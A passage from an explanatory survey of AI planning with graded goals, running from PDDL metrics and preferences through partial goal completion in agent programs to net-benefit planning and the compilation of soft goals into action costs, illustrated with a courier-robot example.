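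The other planner, DRIPS, handles uncertainty. It starts from abstract plans such as "make two deliveries", each covering all the detailed ways to carry it out. DRIPS computes a range for the expected utility of each abstract plan, and the ranges narrow as it fills in details. If the top of one range is below the bottom of another, DRIPS drops the lower plan and all its variants. In a tomato problem with 41 possible plans, it had to compute the expected utility of 12. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it eliminated 89 per cent without evaluating them individually.

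Some plans can be compared without numbers. If two roads lead to the same delivery, and one takes longer and uses more fuel, every user who prefers earlier deliveries and lower fuel use will reject that road, whatever weights they give to time and fuel. Haddawy and Hanks show that applying this reasoning before DRIPS starts cuts the 41 tomato plans to 13.

They call this evidence preliminary. PYRRHUS was tested on only 13 basic problems from one domain, with search rules its designers had written to solve them. DRIPS can consider only plans in a network drawn up beforehand. Still, the results support the claim that a richer measure of success need not make planning hopeless, as long as the measure still contains explicit goals.

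*Planning with Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* (1993) encodes goals as rewards for being in certain states. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each state or step brings a numerical reward and the planner looks for a rule for choosing actions that maximises the total. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe the broader field of decision-theoretic planning as aiming for plans with high expected utility rather than plans that guarantee certain goals.

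Haddawy and Hanks point to a drawback of the Markov approach. The usual reward depends on a single step, but deadlines and aspiration levels concern a whole history. A designer can solve this by making the state record the time elapsed or the tons delivered so far, but this multiplies the number of states. The courier's ten parcels allow 1,024 combinations of delivered and undelivered, and adding a clock that shows one of 120 minutes raises the number of states to 122,880.

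## Numbers enter planning languages and agent programs (1998–2014)

### PDDL gains a metric

In 1998 Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which became the standard language for exchanging planning problems and comparing planners. A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which describes the available actions much as STRIPS does, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. McDermott included a notation for numbers, but it changed between editions, and neither of the first two International Planning Competitions, in 1998 and 2000, used it. People who built planners for real applications kept to their own formats, so their results were hard for others to reproduce.

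Maria Fox and Derek Long organised the third competition, in 2002, and made numbers part of it. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011; first published in 2003) describes the version of the language they designed for it. A numeric fluent can belong to an object, like the fuel level of a truck, or stand alone, like a running total. An action's precondition can compare two arithmetic expressions, and its effects can set, increase or decrease a number. The problem file can also contain a metric, an arithmetic expression for the planner to minimise or maximise.

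Here is "as many as possible" for the courier, with one action from the domain file and then the relevant lines of the problem file:

```
(:action hand-over
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?h - house)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?h) (carrying ?p) (address ?p ?h))
  :effect (and (not (carrying ?p))
               (delivered ?p)
               (increase (parcels-delivered) 1)))

(:init ... (= (parcels-delivered) 0))
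(:goal (and))
(:metric maximize (parcels-delivered))
```

The action `hand-over` works as it did in STRIPS, but it is written once for any parcel `?p` and any house `?h`, so its precondition also checks the address. The last line of its effect is new and adds 1 to `parcels-delivered`. In the problem file, `:init` sets this number to 0. The goal, `(and)`, is an empty conjunction, which holds in every state, so every plan the robot can carry out is valid, including the empty plan. The last line of the file ranks the valid plans by the number of parcels delivered at the end.

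A PDDL2.1 metric can only use numbers, so whoever writes the domain has to create the counter and update it in every action that affects it, even though the state already records which parcels are delivered. Fox and Long call this "instrumenting" a quantity. In their example, a truck must get from Rome to Paris and a car from Paris to Rome. The domain counts fuel, so a planner can minimise fuel use, but it cannot minimise distance until somebody adds a distance counter to the driving action.

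The metric is easy to change because it is in the problem file. In Fox and Long's example, the truck uses 35 units of fuel on the direct road and the car uses 70 via Berlin, so the lowest total is 105. If the metric counts the car's fuel double, the same plan scores 175. Both metrics favour the same routes here, but the same start and goal can have quite different best plans under different metrics.

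PDDL2.1 therefore keeps the Boolean goal and adds a ranking of the plans that achieve it. A planner may ignore the metric during its search and only score the plan it finds, which Fox and Long say was common in the 2002 competition. Such a planner is useless for the courier problem above, because the empty plan already meets the empty goal and the planner can stop immediately with a score of 0.

### Preferences with a price

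In a domain without numbers, PDDL2.1 could rank plans only by their size. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, addressed this in a new version of the language for the fifth competition. They added the preference, a condition that a plan may violate at a cost. The courier problem no longer needs a counter:

```
(:goal (forall (?p - parcel)
         (preference drop-off (delivered ?p))))
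(:metric minimize (is-violated drop-off))
```

The first two lines create one preference for each parcel, all named `drop-off`. The expression `is-violated` counts the preferences with that name that the plan leaves unmet. Doing nothing violates 10, plan 1 violates 6, plan 2 violates 2 and plan 3 violates none, so the ranking is the same as before.

The position of the word `preference` changes how violations are counted. `(preference drop-off (forall (?p - parcel) (delivered ?p)))` expresses a single preference that every parcel is delivered. The counts are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, and plan 2 is again no better than doing nothing. Gerevini and Long illustrate this with a group of tourists who should all visit Paris. One version penalises the plan once if anybody misses Paris, and the other penalises it for each person who does.

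A metric can weight each preference and combine preferences with other quantities to minimise, such as fuel use. If it adds ten times the fuel used to the number of tourists who miss Paris, one unit of fuel counts as much as ten tourists missing Paris. A preference without a name automatically gets a weight of 1.

A single preference is either met or violated, so expressing degrees of success takes several preferences. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) does this in a problem about buying goods at markets and storing them in a depot. The stored amount of each type of goods is a level from 0 to 4, and higher is better. Three preferences apply to each type. The first is violated at levels 0 and 1, the second at 0 and 2, and the third at 0 and 3, with penalties of 12, 10 and 8 respectively. Level 0 therefore has a total penalty of 30, levels 1, 2 and 3 have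 penalties of 12, 10 and 8, and level 4 has none. The penalty falls as the level rises, but in uneven steps of 18, 2, 2 and 8. When a planner cannot store everything, the sizes of these steps determine which goods it leaves behind.

Giving one aim strict priority over another is also awkward. To make a constraint $C$ always matter more than speed, its weight has to exceed any possible time cost, and the author may not know how long a plan could take. Gerevini and Long suggest minimising

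$$\text{violations of } C + 1 - \frac{1}{\text{total time}}.$$

The time term rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so time only breaks ties between plans that both satisfy or both violate $C$. This puts a lexicographic order into a single number, but it works only if every plan lasts at least one unit of time. Suppose one plan violates $C$ and takes 15 minutes, while another satisfies $C$ and takes ten hours. Measured in minutes, they score about 1.93 and 0.998, so the plan that satisfies $C$ wins. Measured in hours, they score −2 and 0.9, so the other plan wins. The empty plan takes no time, so computing its score means dividing by zero. Fox and Long leave it to whoever writes the metric to prevent such cases.

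### Game scores from 0 to 100

The Game Description Language (GDL) makes the score part of the goal. Researchers at Stanford University designed it for a competition in general game playing, first held in 2005, in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must then play it. The rules give each player a whole-number score from 0 to 100 in every final position. In noughts and crosses, for example, a win is usually worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 0.

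The courier problem could be written in GDL as a one-player game. The rule `(<= (goal courier 80) (true (delivered-count 8)))` gives the courier 80 points if the game ends with eight parcels delivered, and ten similar rules cover the other counts. GDL has no built-in arithmetic, so the author would also have to state that 8 comes after 7.

GDL allows only 101 possible scores, so a lone player who can finish the game has a best reachable score. PDDL metrics have no such limit. GDL is also stricter because the score depends only on the final position. If the courier is to lose points for driving down a certain street, the final position must record that it did.

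### Fluents that remember

An author can make the final state show this by adding fluents that record what has happened. Poole's robot tracked its remaining resources this way, and the PDDL example uses a counter to track deliveries. Many aims need only a clock, a counter or a flag, which is a true-or-false fluent that switches on when something happens and then stays on. The table shows all three during part of a courier's day.

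| Event | Minutes so far | Returns to depot | School street used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the depot | 0 | 0 | no |
| Drive down School Street to house 1 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Return to the depot | 14 | 1 | yes |
| Take the main road to house 2 | 22 | 1 | yes |

Without these records, the last state shows only that the robot is at house 2. The records turn "reach house 2 within 30 minutes" into a condition on the clock and "return to the depot as rarely as possible" into minimising the counter. "Never use School Street" requires the flag to be off at the end, so this plan fails.

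The general method is to keep a memory $m$ beside the ordinary state $s$ and to update it after every action $a$:

$$m_i = u(m_{i-1}, a_i, s_i).$$

If $m_n$ contains everything about the past that matters, the value of the whole history is a function $f(s_n, m_n)$ of the last state and its memory. In principle this works for any aim, since $m$ could be a complete log of the plan. But with a complete log, no two histories would lead to the same combination of state and memory, so a planner could not treat different routes to the same situation as equivalent. A useful memory keeps as little as possible, because each flag doubles the number of states, and an unbounded clock or counter makes that number infinite.

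PDDL3 has operators for aims of this sort, so the author doesn't have to add the memory by hand. Gerevini and Long define them over the sequence of states $S_0, \ldots, S_n$ that a plan produces. "Always φ" means that the condition φ holds in every state, "sometime φ" means that it holds in at least one, and "within $t$ φ" means that it holds in at least one state no later than time $t$. The initial state counts, so a robot that starts at the depot has already met "sometime at the depot", and a flag for this aim has to start switched on.

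A single flag is not enough for "at most once φ", which allows φ to be true during only one unbroken stretch. A planner can track this with a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one item at a time. Suppose the robot should visit the market at most once. The automaton starts in "not yet", moves to "there" when the robot arrives and to "left" when it drives away. If the robot comes back, the automaton enters "broken" and stays there. The plan violates the preference if the automaton ends in "broken".

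Another PDDL3 operator, "sometime after", covers aims such as "whenever the robot collects a signature, it must later be at the office". The automaton moves from "settled" to "owing" when the robot collects a signature. Unlike a flag that stays on once set, it returns to "settled" when the robot is at the office.

Compiling a temporal preference adds the automaton's internal state to the planning problem as ordinary fluents, which change as the robot acts. The preference then concerns only the last state, so a planner that doesn't support temporal operators can handle it. The fluents also show which preferences are still open, so the planner can direct its search towards meeting them. In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini (2019) later proposed and evaluated a translation that doesn't need automata.

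### When there is always a better plan

Fox and Long point out that a metric can leave a problem without a best plan. Suppose their truck and car each start with 100 units of fuel, and the metric is to maximise the total fuel left. The trips use at least 105 units, so at most 95 remain. If a refuelling action adds 10 units without penalty, using it once raises the score to 105, twice to 115, and so on, even though the trips don't require it. The domain sets no limit on tank size, so any plan can be improved by refuelling again. There would be a best plan if refuelling drew on a finite reservoir.

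The same thing can happen when the only extra action is waiting. Suppose one new parcel reaches the courier's depot every minute, always for a house on the route of plan 3, and the robot can carry any number of parcels. Once it leaves, the round takes 120 minutes, and the company records all its deliveries at the end. A robot that waits $n$ minutes before leaving delivers $10 + n$ parcels, so waiting one more minute always adds a parcel. A robot that always waits for the extra parcel never leaves and delivers nothing.

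There may be no best plan even if the score has an upper limit. Suppose a robot that waits $n$ minutes before leaving scores $1 - 1/(10+n)$. The score starts at 0.9, reaches 0.99 after 90 minutes and keeps rising without ever reaching 1, so there is no best time to leave.

One fix is to set a horizon. If only rounds finished by minute 480 count, the robot should wait 360 minutes and deliver 370 parcels. There is now a best plan, but its timing depends entirely on the horizon the author chooses, and the customers with the original ten parcels wait six hours before the robot sets off. A horizon guarantees a best plan if every action takes at least some fixed time, such as a minute, and the robot always has finitely many actions to choose from, because then only finitely many plans fit within the horizon. PDDL2.1 meets the second condition because Fox and Long do not let numbers serve as arguments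 of actions, so an author cannot write "fly at altitude $x$" for every real number $x$.

An author can instead cap the value. If parcels beyond the hundredth add nothing, waiting 90 minutes is enough. But waiting 900 minutes is just as good, and a planner that breaks ties arbitrarily may choose it. The cap also has to be reachable. The score $1 - 1/(10+n)$ never reaches 1, so capping it at 1 changes nothing, while capping it at 0.99 gives a best plan.

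Discounting makes delay itself costly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the objective is

$$(10 + n) \times 0.99^{120+n}.$$

Waiting another minute raises the score as long as $(11 + n) \times 0.99$ is greater than $10 + n$, that is, for $n$ below 89. The best score, about 12.1, comes from waiting either 89 or 90 minutes, compared with 3.0 for leaving at once. However, discounting fails if the gains from waiting grow fast enough. If the stock of parcels grew by 2 per cent a minute, each minute would multiply the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, and the robot would again have no best time to leave.

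### What no planner can decide

Fox and Long explain that no program can check in advance, for every problem in PDDL2.1, whether a best plan exists. They rely on Malte Helmert's 2002 result that once a planning language has numeric fluents, even the question of whether any plan reaches the goal is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

No algorithm can decide, for every planning problem with numeric fluents, whether a plan exists, because such a problem can imitate a computer program. Numeric fluents act as the program's variables, and true-or-false fluents record which line comes next. Each action carries out one line, such as "add 1 to $x$" or "if $x$ is 0, go to line 7", and the goal is to reach the "stop" line. A plan exists exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

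Numeric planning can be undecidable even with rather simple arithmetic. In "simple numeric planning", conditions are linear and actions can only add constants to the numbers. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* notes that this problem stays undecidable even when no condition involves more than one number. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) recounts that Helmert's work showed the problem to be decidable with one numeric variable and undecidable with three. In 2023 Gnad and colleagues showed that two numeric variables and one true-or-false variable already make it undecidable. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that it is decidable with exactly two numeric variables and no others.

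Despite these results, a planner can eventually find a plan if one exists, by trying all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on. If none exists, it may never be able to establish that. This affects a maximiser more than a planner with a Boolean goal, because a maximiser has to rule out every better plan, and its search for one may never end.

If each number can take only finitely many values, there are finitely many states and the difficulty disappears in principle. The original courier problem, with its ten parcels, is an example. Limiting the number of steps has the same effect, because the planner can then check every plan.

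### Pollock's case against optimal plans

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock objects to the search for a best plan on different grounds. He agrees that plans should be judged by the probabilities and values of their outcomes, but he rejects the rule that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. He is concerned with agents like a planetary rover, which keep learning and acquiring new goals. They cannot redo all their planning each time this happens, so they make many small "local" plans.

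In Pollock's example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. If delivering to office 1 is worth 8 after costs and delivering to office 2 is worth 7, the robot should apparently choose office 1. But if recharging the battery, an unrelated errand, is worth 5, then delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth 12, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. That plan loses to delivering to office 1 and recharging, which is worth 13, but adding one more errand to the office 2 plan can beat 13. If there is always another worthwhile errand, every plan has a better competitor, so a rule that allows only plans with no better competitor forbids the robot to adopt any plan.

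Pollock argues against excluding "office 2, then recharge" as a competitor on the grounds that it is an artificial combination, because a ban on combinations would also exclude plans we want the agent to find. Suppose a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Taking both at once may damage its springs, so two trips are better. The best plan is then "gold on one trip, silver on the other", which is also a combination of two unrelated plans.

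The argument depends on there always being another worthwhile errand, but in the original courier problem, once the robot has delivered all ten parcels, nothing it adds to the plan can raise the count. The plan "office 1" then ranks below a longer plan only because it is unfinished, and the ranking still leads to a best complete plan. Pollock accepts this for what he calls toy problems, and says that a successful mail-delivery robot might well work this way.

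His point applies more strongly to plans of different length. Plan 1 delivers four parcels in 20 minutes, and plan 3 delivers ten in 120. Ranking them by parcels ignores any useful work the robot could do in the 100 minutes that plan 1 leaves free. If it could spend that time on a more valuable job, plan 1 might be the better start. Williamson and Hanks's planner PYRRHUS avoids this mistake by comparing unfinished plans by the best and worst ways of completing them.

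Pollock considers a similar solution, comparing only "universal" plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence. Nothing can be added to such a plan, so the ranking makes sense, but he argues that no real agent could construct one. Even 300 yes-or-no features give $2^{300}$ possible situations, or about $10^{90}$.

Yet one of Pollock's own puzzles shows that an agent can sometimes find an optimal plan without considering every situation. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but it removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The player has 300 turns to press a button and may pay $1 between turns to look at the table.

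A first press succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it earns $53 on average after costs. If the agent looks and finds the block still there, the block must be greasy, and a second press would earn only $8 on average. The best plan is therefore to press every button once and never look. Pollock reports that everyone he asked found this plan quickly, whereas the planners he surveyed could not solve the puzzle. He concludes that agents need local plans. The puzzle also shows that optimality can still be a usable standard in problems far too large to solve state by state.

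His alternative gives expected value a different role. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan $M$. It judges a change $C$ by the difference that the change makes:

$$\mathrm{MEV}(C, M) = EV(M \Delta C) - EV(M),$$

where $M \Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. The agent may make the change if this number is positive. If the office robot's master plan is "office 1", adding the recharge gains 5, while switching to office 2 loses 1. A change can also remove several plans and add others, as when the agent replaces the single trip with gold and silver by two trips.

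Pollock ranks only whole master plans by expected value, and he asks the agent to keep improving its master plan rather than find an optimal one. He distinguishes this from Simon's satisficing, in which an agent keeps an acceptable plan once it has found one, because his agent replaces its plan whenever it finds a better one. The quality of the master plan depends on which changes the agent thinks of, and Pollock offers only tentative ideas about how it should look for them.

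### Partial completion in agent programs

An agent that revises its plans while acting also needs to track its progress. Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which the program stores its beliefs, its desires and its intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. It usually picks these plans from a ready-made library. Most such programs treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, so a goal that is almost finished still counts as incomplete.

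*Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents* (van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, 2012) proposes a framework that includes degrees of satisfaction in the definition of a goal. Each goal has a progress metric, which is an ordered set of values $A$, and a completion value $a_{\min}$ at which the goal counts as fully achieved. A function $\phi(s)$ gives the progress in state $s$, and another, $\hat\phi(s, m)$, estimates the most progress the agent could reach from $s$ with means $m$, such as a particular plan or supply of fuel.

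For the courier, $A$ could be the numbers from 0 to 10 and $a_{\min}$ could be 10. Suppose the robot has delivered four parcels when a road closes, and it can now deliver at most eight in total. Then $\phi = 4$ and $\hat\phi = 8$. Because 8 is below 10, the agent can conclude that it cannot complete the goal, and it can ask for help or negotiate a lower target. Success would not be guaranteed even if $\hat\phi$ were 10, because $\hat\phi$ only estimates the best case. If $\hat\phi$ is too high, the agent may continue with a hopeless goal, and if it is too low, the agent may give up too early.

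The value of partial progress depends on the goal. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith describe a team responding to a chemical leak. If darkness stops the team from searching the whole forest, searching part of it is still worthwhile, because every person brought to safety counts. But setting up only two of the three road blocks is not acceptable, because people could enter the danger zone by the open road, so headquarters sends another team to set up the third.

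Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith leave open how an agent should compute its progress. In *Quantifying the Completeness of Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (2014), Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues offered two kinds of measure, one based on resources used and one on effects achieved. The resource-based measure divides the amount of each resource used so far by that amount plus what the agent still needs, then averages these fractions over all resources.

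Their example is a Mars rover that has to examine a rock, drive to a canyon and survey it. The rover has just finished examining the rock.

| Resource | Used so far | Still needed, at least | Still needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill uses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory | 40 | 120 | 150 |
| Seconds | 150 | 480 | 860 |

With the lowest estimates of what remains, completeness is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{40}{160} + \frac{150}{630}\right) \approx 49.6\%.$$

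With the highest estimates, the fractions are 1/2, 40/190 and 150/1,010, which average 28.6 per cent. The gap is large because the rover has not yet decided how to examine its target in the canyon, which it can do with or without the drill. The drill also has a surprisingly large influence on the first figure, which would be only 24.4 per cent if we left out the drill and averaged the other two fractions. Thangarajah and colleagues treat all resources as equally important, though they say designers could add weights.

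This measures effort, which can increase without progress. If the courier drives around lost for 40 minutes and still needs 120 minutes for its round, it has used 40 of 160 minutes and counts as "25 per cent complete" without delivering anything. Thangarajah and colleagues recognise that resources spent on failed plans require a correction, but leave it to future work.

Their other measure is the share of effects that the agent has achieved. Surveying the canyon succeeds when the rover has a list of targets and has measured one of them, so with only the list it is 50 per cent complete. Also counting the positioning of the robot arm, a necessary side effect, lowers the figure to 33 per cent. Counting every effect that might occur lowers it to 20 per cent, because the list is then one of five effects. The five include a spectral profile and a thermal profile of the target, but the rover needs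 only one of these. Unless the program stops counting the other, a successful survey ends at 80 per cent.

Thangarajah and colleagues suggested that an agent with conflicting goals might continue with the more complete one. Eight years later, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) noted in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* that it might also choose the less complete one, so that every goal gets its turn. They extended the measures to maintenance goals, in which the agent has to keep a condition true indefinitely, such as having enough charge to return to base. The agent can estimate its future resource use to foresee when it would break such a condition. If the courier has 50 per cent charge, needs 30 per cent to get home and would use 25 per cent on the next delivery, it can postpone the delivery and recharge.

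## Turning optional goals into action costs (2004–2025)

### More goals than a plan can achieve

Telescopes such as Hubble receive far more observation requests than they can carry out, and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks geologists want examined. In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, Smith (2004) called these over-subscription problems, in which the planner must choose from many goals of differing value a set that fits the available time and resources. Most planners at the time accepted only all-or-nothing goals, so they could not make this choice.

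Engineers usually dealt with such problems greedily, taking the goals in order of importance and adding each one to the schedule if it still fitted. This works reasonably well for a satellite that needs little time to turn between targets, because each observation uses about the same resources whatever comes before it. A rover has to drive between rocks, so the resources needed for one goal depend on the others. In one of Smith's examples, a rover with eight units of energy needs 4 to reach a rock, 3 to take a sample there and 1 to take a picture. It can do both tasks with exactly 8 units, because it drives to the rock only once. Counting the drive separately for each task gives 7 units for the sample and 5 for the picture, which wrongly suggests that the rover has enough energy for only one of them.

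Smith simplified the task to an orienteering problem, a relative of the travelling salesman problem in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from the cities he visits. Here the cities are rocks, and the prizes come from the experiments. The solution gives an ordinary planner the goals to pursue and their order. In preliminary tests with 10 to 100 rocks, the resulting plans were typically worth 10 to 30 per cent more than greedy ones. The choice of goals mattered most when they were widely scattered, and greedy planning did as well when the rover had resources to spare.

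### Net benefit

An over-subscription problem has a budget, such as 60 minutes, but no exchange rate between minutes and parcels. Van den Briel and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, concentrated on a variant that does have one. It scores a plan $p$ by its net benefit, the utility of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

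$$NB(p) = \sum_{g \text{ achieved by } p} u(g) - c(p).$$

Each $g$ is a soft goal, which a plan may leave unmet, and $u(g)$ is its utility. The 2008 International Planning Competition used the same objective, as ICAPS's *Net Benefit Satisficing track* sets out.

Suppose each parcel the courier delivers is worth 1 and each minute costs 0.05. Plan 1 earns 4 and costs 1, so its net benefit is 3. Plan 2 earns 8 and costs 3, for a net benefit of 5. Plan 3 earns 10 and costs 6, for a net benefit of 4, and doing nothing has a net benefit of 0. Plan 2 is best because plan 3's two extra parcels are worth 2 but take another hour, which costs 3. A low enough price per minute would put plan 3 ahead. With a budget of 120 minutes and no price on time, an over-subscription planner would choose plan 3.

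Even a goal that is worth more than it costs may not belong in the best plan. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, describe a truck that starts at A with three packages. It has four possible goals, which are to deliver one package to each of B, C, D and E. Driving to B costs 40 and a delivery there is worth 50, but the best plan leaves out B and goes to C, D and E, where deliveries are worth 100, 300 and 100. A planner that fixes its goals in advance may pick all four and then find no plan, because there are only three packages.

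Benton and colleagues' planner, SapaPS, chooses goals during the search instead. Since every goal is optional, any sequence of actions the truck can carry out is a valid plan. SapaPS can therefore keep the best plan found so far and replace it with better ones until it runs out of time or memory, or proves that no better plan exists.

### Collect or forgo

Emil Keyder and Hector Geffner showed that net-benefit problems don't need a special planner. Their *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, first published in 2009, translates such a problem into an ordinary STRIPS problem with compulsory goals and action costs. The plan with the lowest total action cost for the translated problem contains the plan with the highest net benefit for the original one.

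The translation adds a marker for each soft goal, a fluent meaning that the plan has settled the account for that goal. Every marker is a compulsory goal. The planner can obtain it free of charge if the soft goal holds, or pay the goal's utility if it does not. For parcel 3, the new actions are:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `end` | normal mode is on | normal mode goes off, end mode goes on | 0 |
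| `collect` parcel 3 | end mode is on, parcel 3 is delivered, its account is open | parcel 3's account is settled | 0 |
| `forgo` parcel 3 | end mode is on, parcel 3 is not delivered, its account is open | parcel 3's account is settled | 1 |

STRIPS preconditions can only require a fluent to be true, so "parcel 3 is not delivered" is a separate fluent that always has the opposite value to "parcel 3 is delivered".

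Every original action, such as driving or handing over a parcel, keeps its cost and gains the precondition that normal mode is on. No action switches normal mode back on, so the robot cannot do anything in the world after `end`. Without this rule, a plan could collect for a goal that holds only briefly. For example, if "the robot is at the depot" were a soft goal, the plan could collect for it at the start, and the robot would never have to return.

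To prove that the translation works, we can extend any plan $p$ for the original problem to a plan $p'$ by appending `end` and then, for each soft goal, `collect` if the goal holds and `forgo` if it does not. The plan $p'$ obtains every marker, and it still meets any compulsory goals of the original problem because the new actions do not change the original fluents.

Conversely, every plan for the translated problem has this form, because it can use original actions only before `end`, can obtain markers only after `end`, and can obtain each marker only once. Removing `end` and everything after it therefore leaves a plan for the original problem.

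Now let $U$ be the total utility of all the soft goals. The cost of the longer plan is

$$c'(p') = c(p) + \sum_{g \text{ not achieved}} u(g) = c(p) + U - \sum_{g \text{ achieved}} u(g) = U - NB(p).$$

Since $U$ is the same for every plan, any increase in net benefit lowers the compiled cost by the same amount. The compiled plan with the lowest cost therefore has the highest net benefit. In the courier example, $U$ is 10, so the net benefit and the compiled cost in each row add up to 10.

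| Plan | Net benefit | Cost of minutes | Utility forgone | Compiled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Plan 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The compiled problem has a Boolean goal, "all accounts settled", and the plan in every row of the table achieves it. Action costs can therefore rank plans that deliver different numbers of parcels, which they cannot do under the goal "all delivered".

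An earlier translation by Stefan Edelkamp gave each soft goal a numeric variable and used a metric that depended on the values of these variables in the final state. Keyder and Geffner point out that the heuristics of the time, which planners use to estimate how far a state is from the goal, could not handle this metric. Their own translation needs only action costs.

The courier's ten accounts can be settled in 3,628,800 different orders, all at the same cost, and a planner could waste a lot of time comparing them. To avoid this, Keyder and Geffner fix an arbitrary order by making each marker a precondition for settling the next account.

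### Compiled problems against dedicated planners

Keyder and Geffner tested the translation on the 2008 competition's track for optimal net-benefit planners, which had 30 problems in each of six domains. Gamer, the winner of the track, had solved 71 of the 180 original problems, Mips-XXL 55 and a version of HSP\* 49. On the translated problems, two ordinary cost-minimising versions of HSP\* solved 78 and 71, and Mips-XXL solved 50. The ordinary version of Gamer could not handle the numeric variables in three of the domains, but in the other three it solved 47 problems, compared with 42 before translation.

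The rise from 49 to 78 does not measure the effect of the encoding alone, because the more successful ordinary version of HSP\* also used a different search algorithm from the net-benefit version. The net-benefit version computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals, which would mean 1,024 subsets for the courier.

The gap was wider among planners that look for good plans without proving them optimal. Keyder and Geffner gave 110 compiled problems to LAMA, which had won the 2008 track for ordinary planners of this kind. They gave the original problems to three net-benefit planners. They report that LAMA found the best plan, counting ties, for 98 problems, although the entries in their table add up to 97. The best of the other three, Mips-XXL, did so for 34. LAMA may have done better only because it was a stronger planner, but access to stronger planners is the main practical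 reason for compiling.

Benton and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion. They compared YochanPS, an adaptation of SapaPS that handles soft goals directly, with YochanCOST, which compiles them into action costs. YochanPS did better on the competition benchmarks. Keyder and Geffner attribute this to two weaknesses of YochanCOST. It did not fix the order in which a plan marks each soft goal as achieved or forgone, and its heuristic was so uninformative about costs that its plans forwent every soft goal. Forgoing every soft goal is always an option in a compiled problem, so a planner with a poor heuristic may settle for that plan. According to *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), Keyder and Geffner's compilation has nonetheless become the most common method for net-benefit problems in practice.

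Compiling soft goals away does not make them easy to plan for. Planning with soft goals is in the same standard complexity class as planning without them, but *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* uses a finer analysis that measures how difficulty depends on a chosen feature of the problem. By that measure, finding the cheapest plan is no harder than finding the shortest one if every action costs a positive whole number, but it appears to be substantially harder if some actions are free. Net-benefit planning falls into this apparently harder category even if all its costs and utilities are positive whole numbers. This is consistent with the translation, which adds free actions (`end` and `collect`) to problems that may have had none.

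Over-subscription and net-benefit planning also differ in complexity. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) analyses both as optimisation problems with limited budgets. If all goals have the same reward and all actions the same cost, over-subscription planning falls into an easier complexity class, but the class of net-benefit planning does not change.

### Goals that are worth more or less together

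Net benefit sums the utilities of individual goals, so it relies on the additive independence that Haddawy and Hanks required. For example, the value of a parcel must not depend on which other parcels arrive. Goals that share costs, like the rover's sample and picture, can still meet this condition.

Suppose parcels 1 and 2 contain identical copies of a contract, so delivering either is worth 1 and delivering both is also worth only 1. Keyder and Geffner handle such cases by attaching a utility to a combination of fluents. Here, "both delivered" gets a utility of −1, which cancels the value of the second copy.

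The basic translation accepts only positive utilities, so this penalty becomes an equal reward for the opposite condition, "at least one of the two is undelivered". This raises every plan's score by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Copies delivered | Intended value | Value with the replacement | Utility forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

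A new fluent represents the combined condition. If the condition holds at the end of the plan, zero-cost actions can make the fluent true. The fluent has its own marker, like any other soft goal. Goals that are worth more together need a positive utility for the combination. If parcels 9 and 10 contain the two halves of a table, each can have a utility of 0 and the pair a utility of 2. Haddawy and Hanks's product formula could not express this case.

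The drawback is that somebody has to supply many utilities. Ten goals have 1,023 non-empty combinations, and a fully general utility function may need a number for each. If goals interact only in pairs, 55 numbers are enough. A patent document, *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies*, identifies two difficulties: expressing the dependencies compactly, and handling them together with interactions between costs. Speck and Katz (2021) allow any dependency by defining utility as a function of the whole state.

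### Keeping value and cost apart

Keyder and Geffner's translation adds minutes and missed parcels together, so it needs an exchange rate between them. Over-subscription problems have no such rate. *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions* (Katz, Keyder and colleagues, 2019) adapts the translation to these problems by giving each action two costs. The primary cost is the utility forgone, which the planner minimises. The secondary cost is the action's original cost, and the plan's total secondary cost must stay within the budget. With a budget of 60 minutes, the courier's primary cost is 10 for doing nothing, 6 for plan 1 and 2 for plan 2. Plan 3 would have a primary cost of 0, but its 120 minutes exceed the budget.

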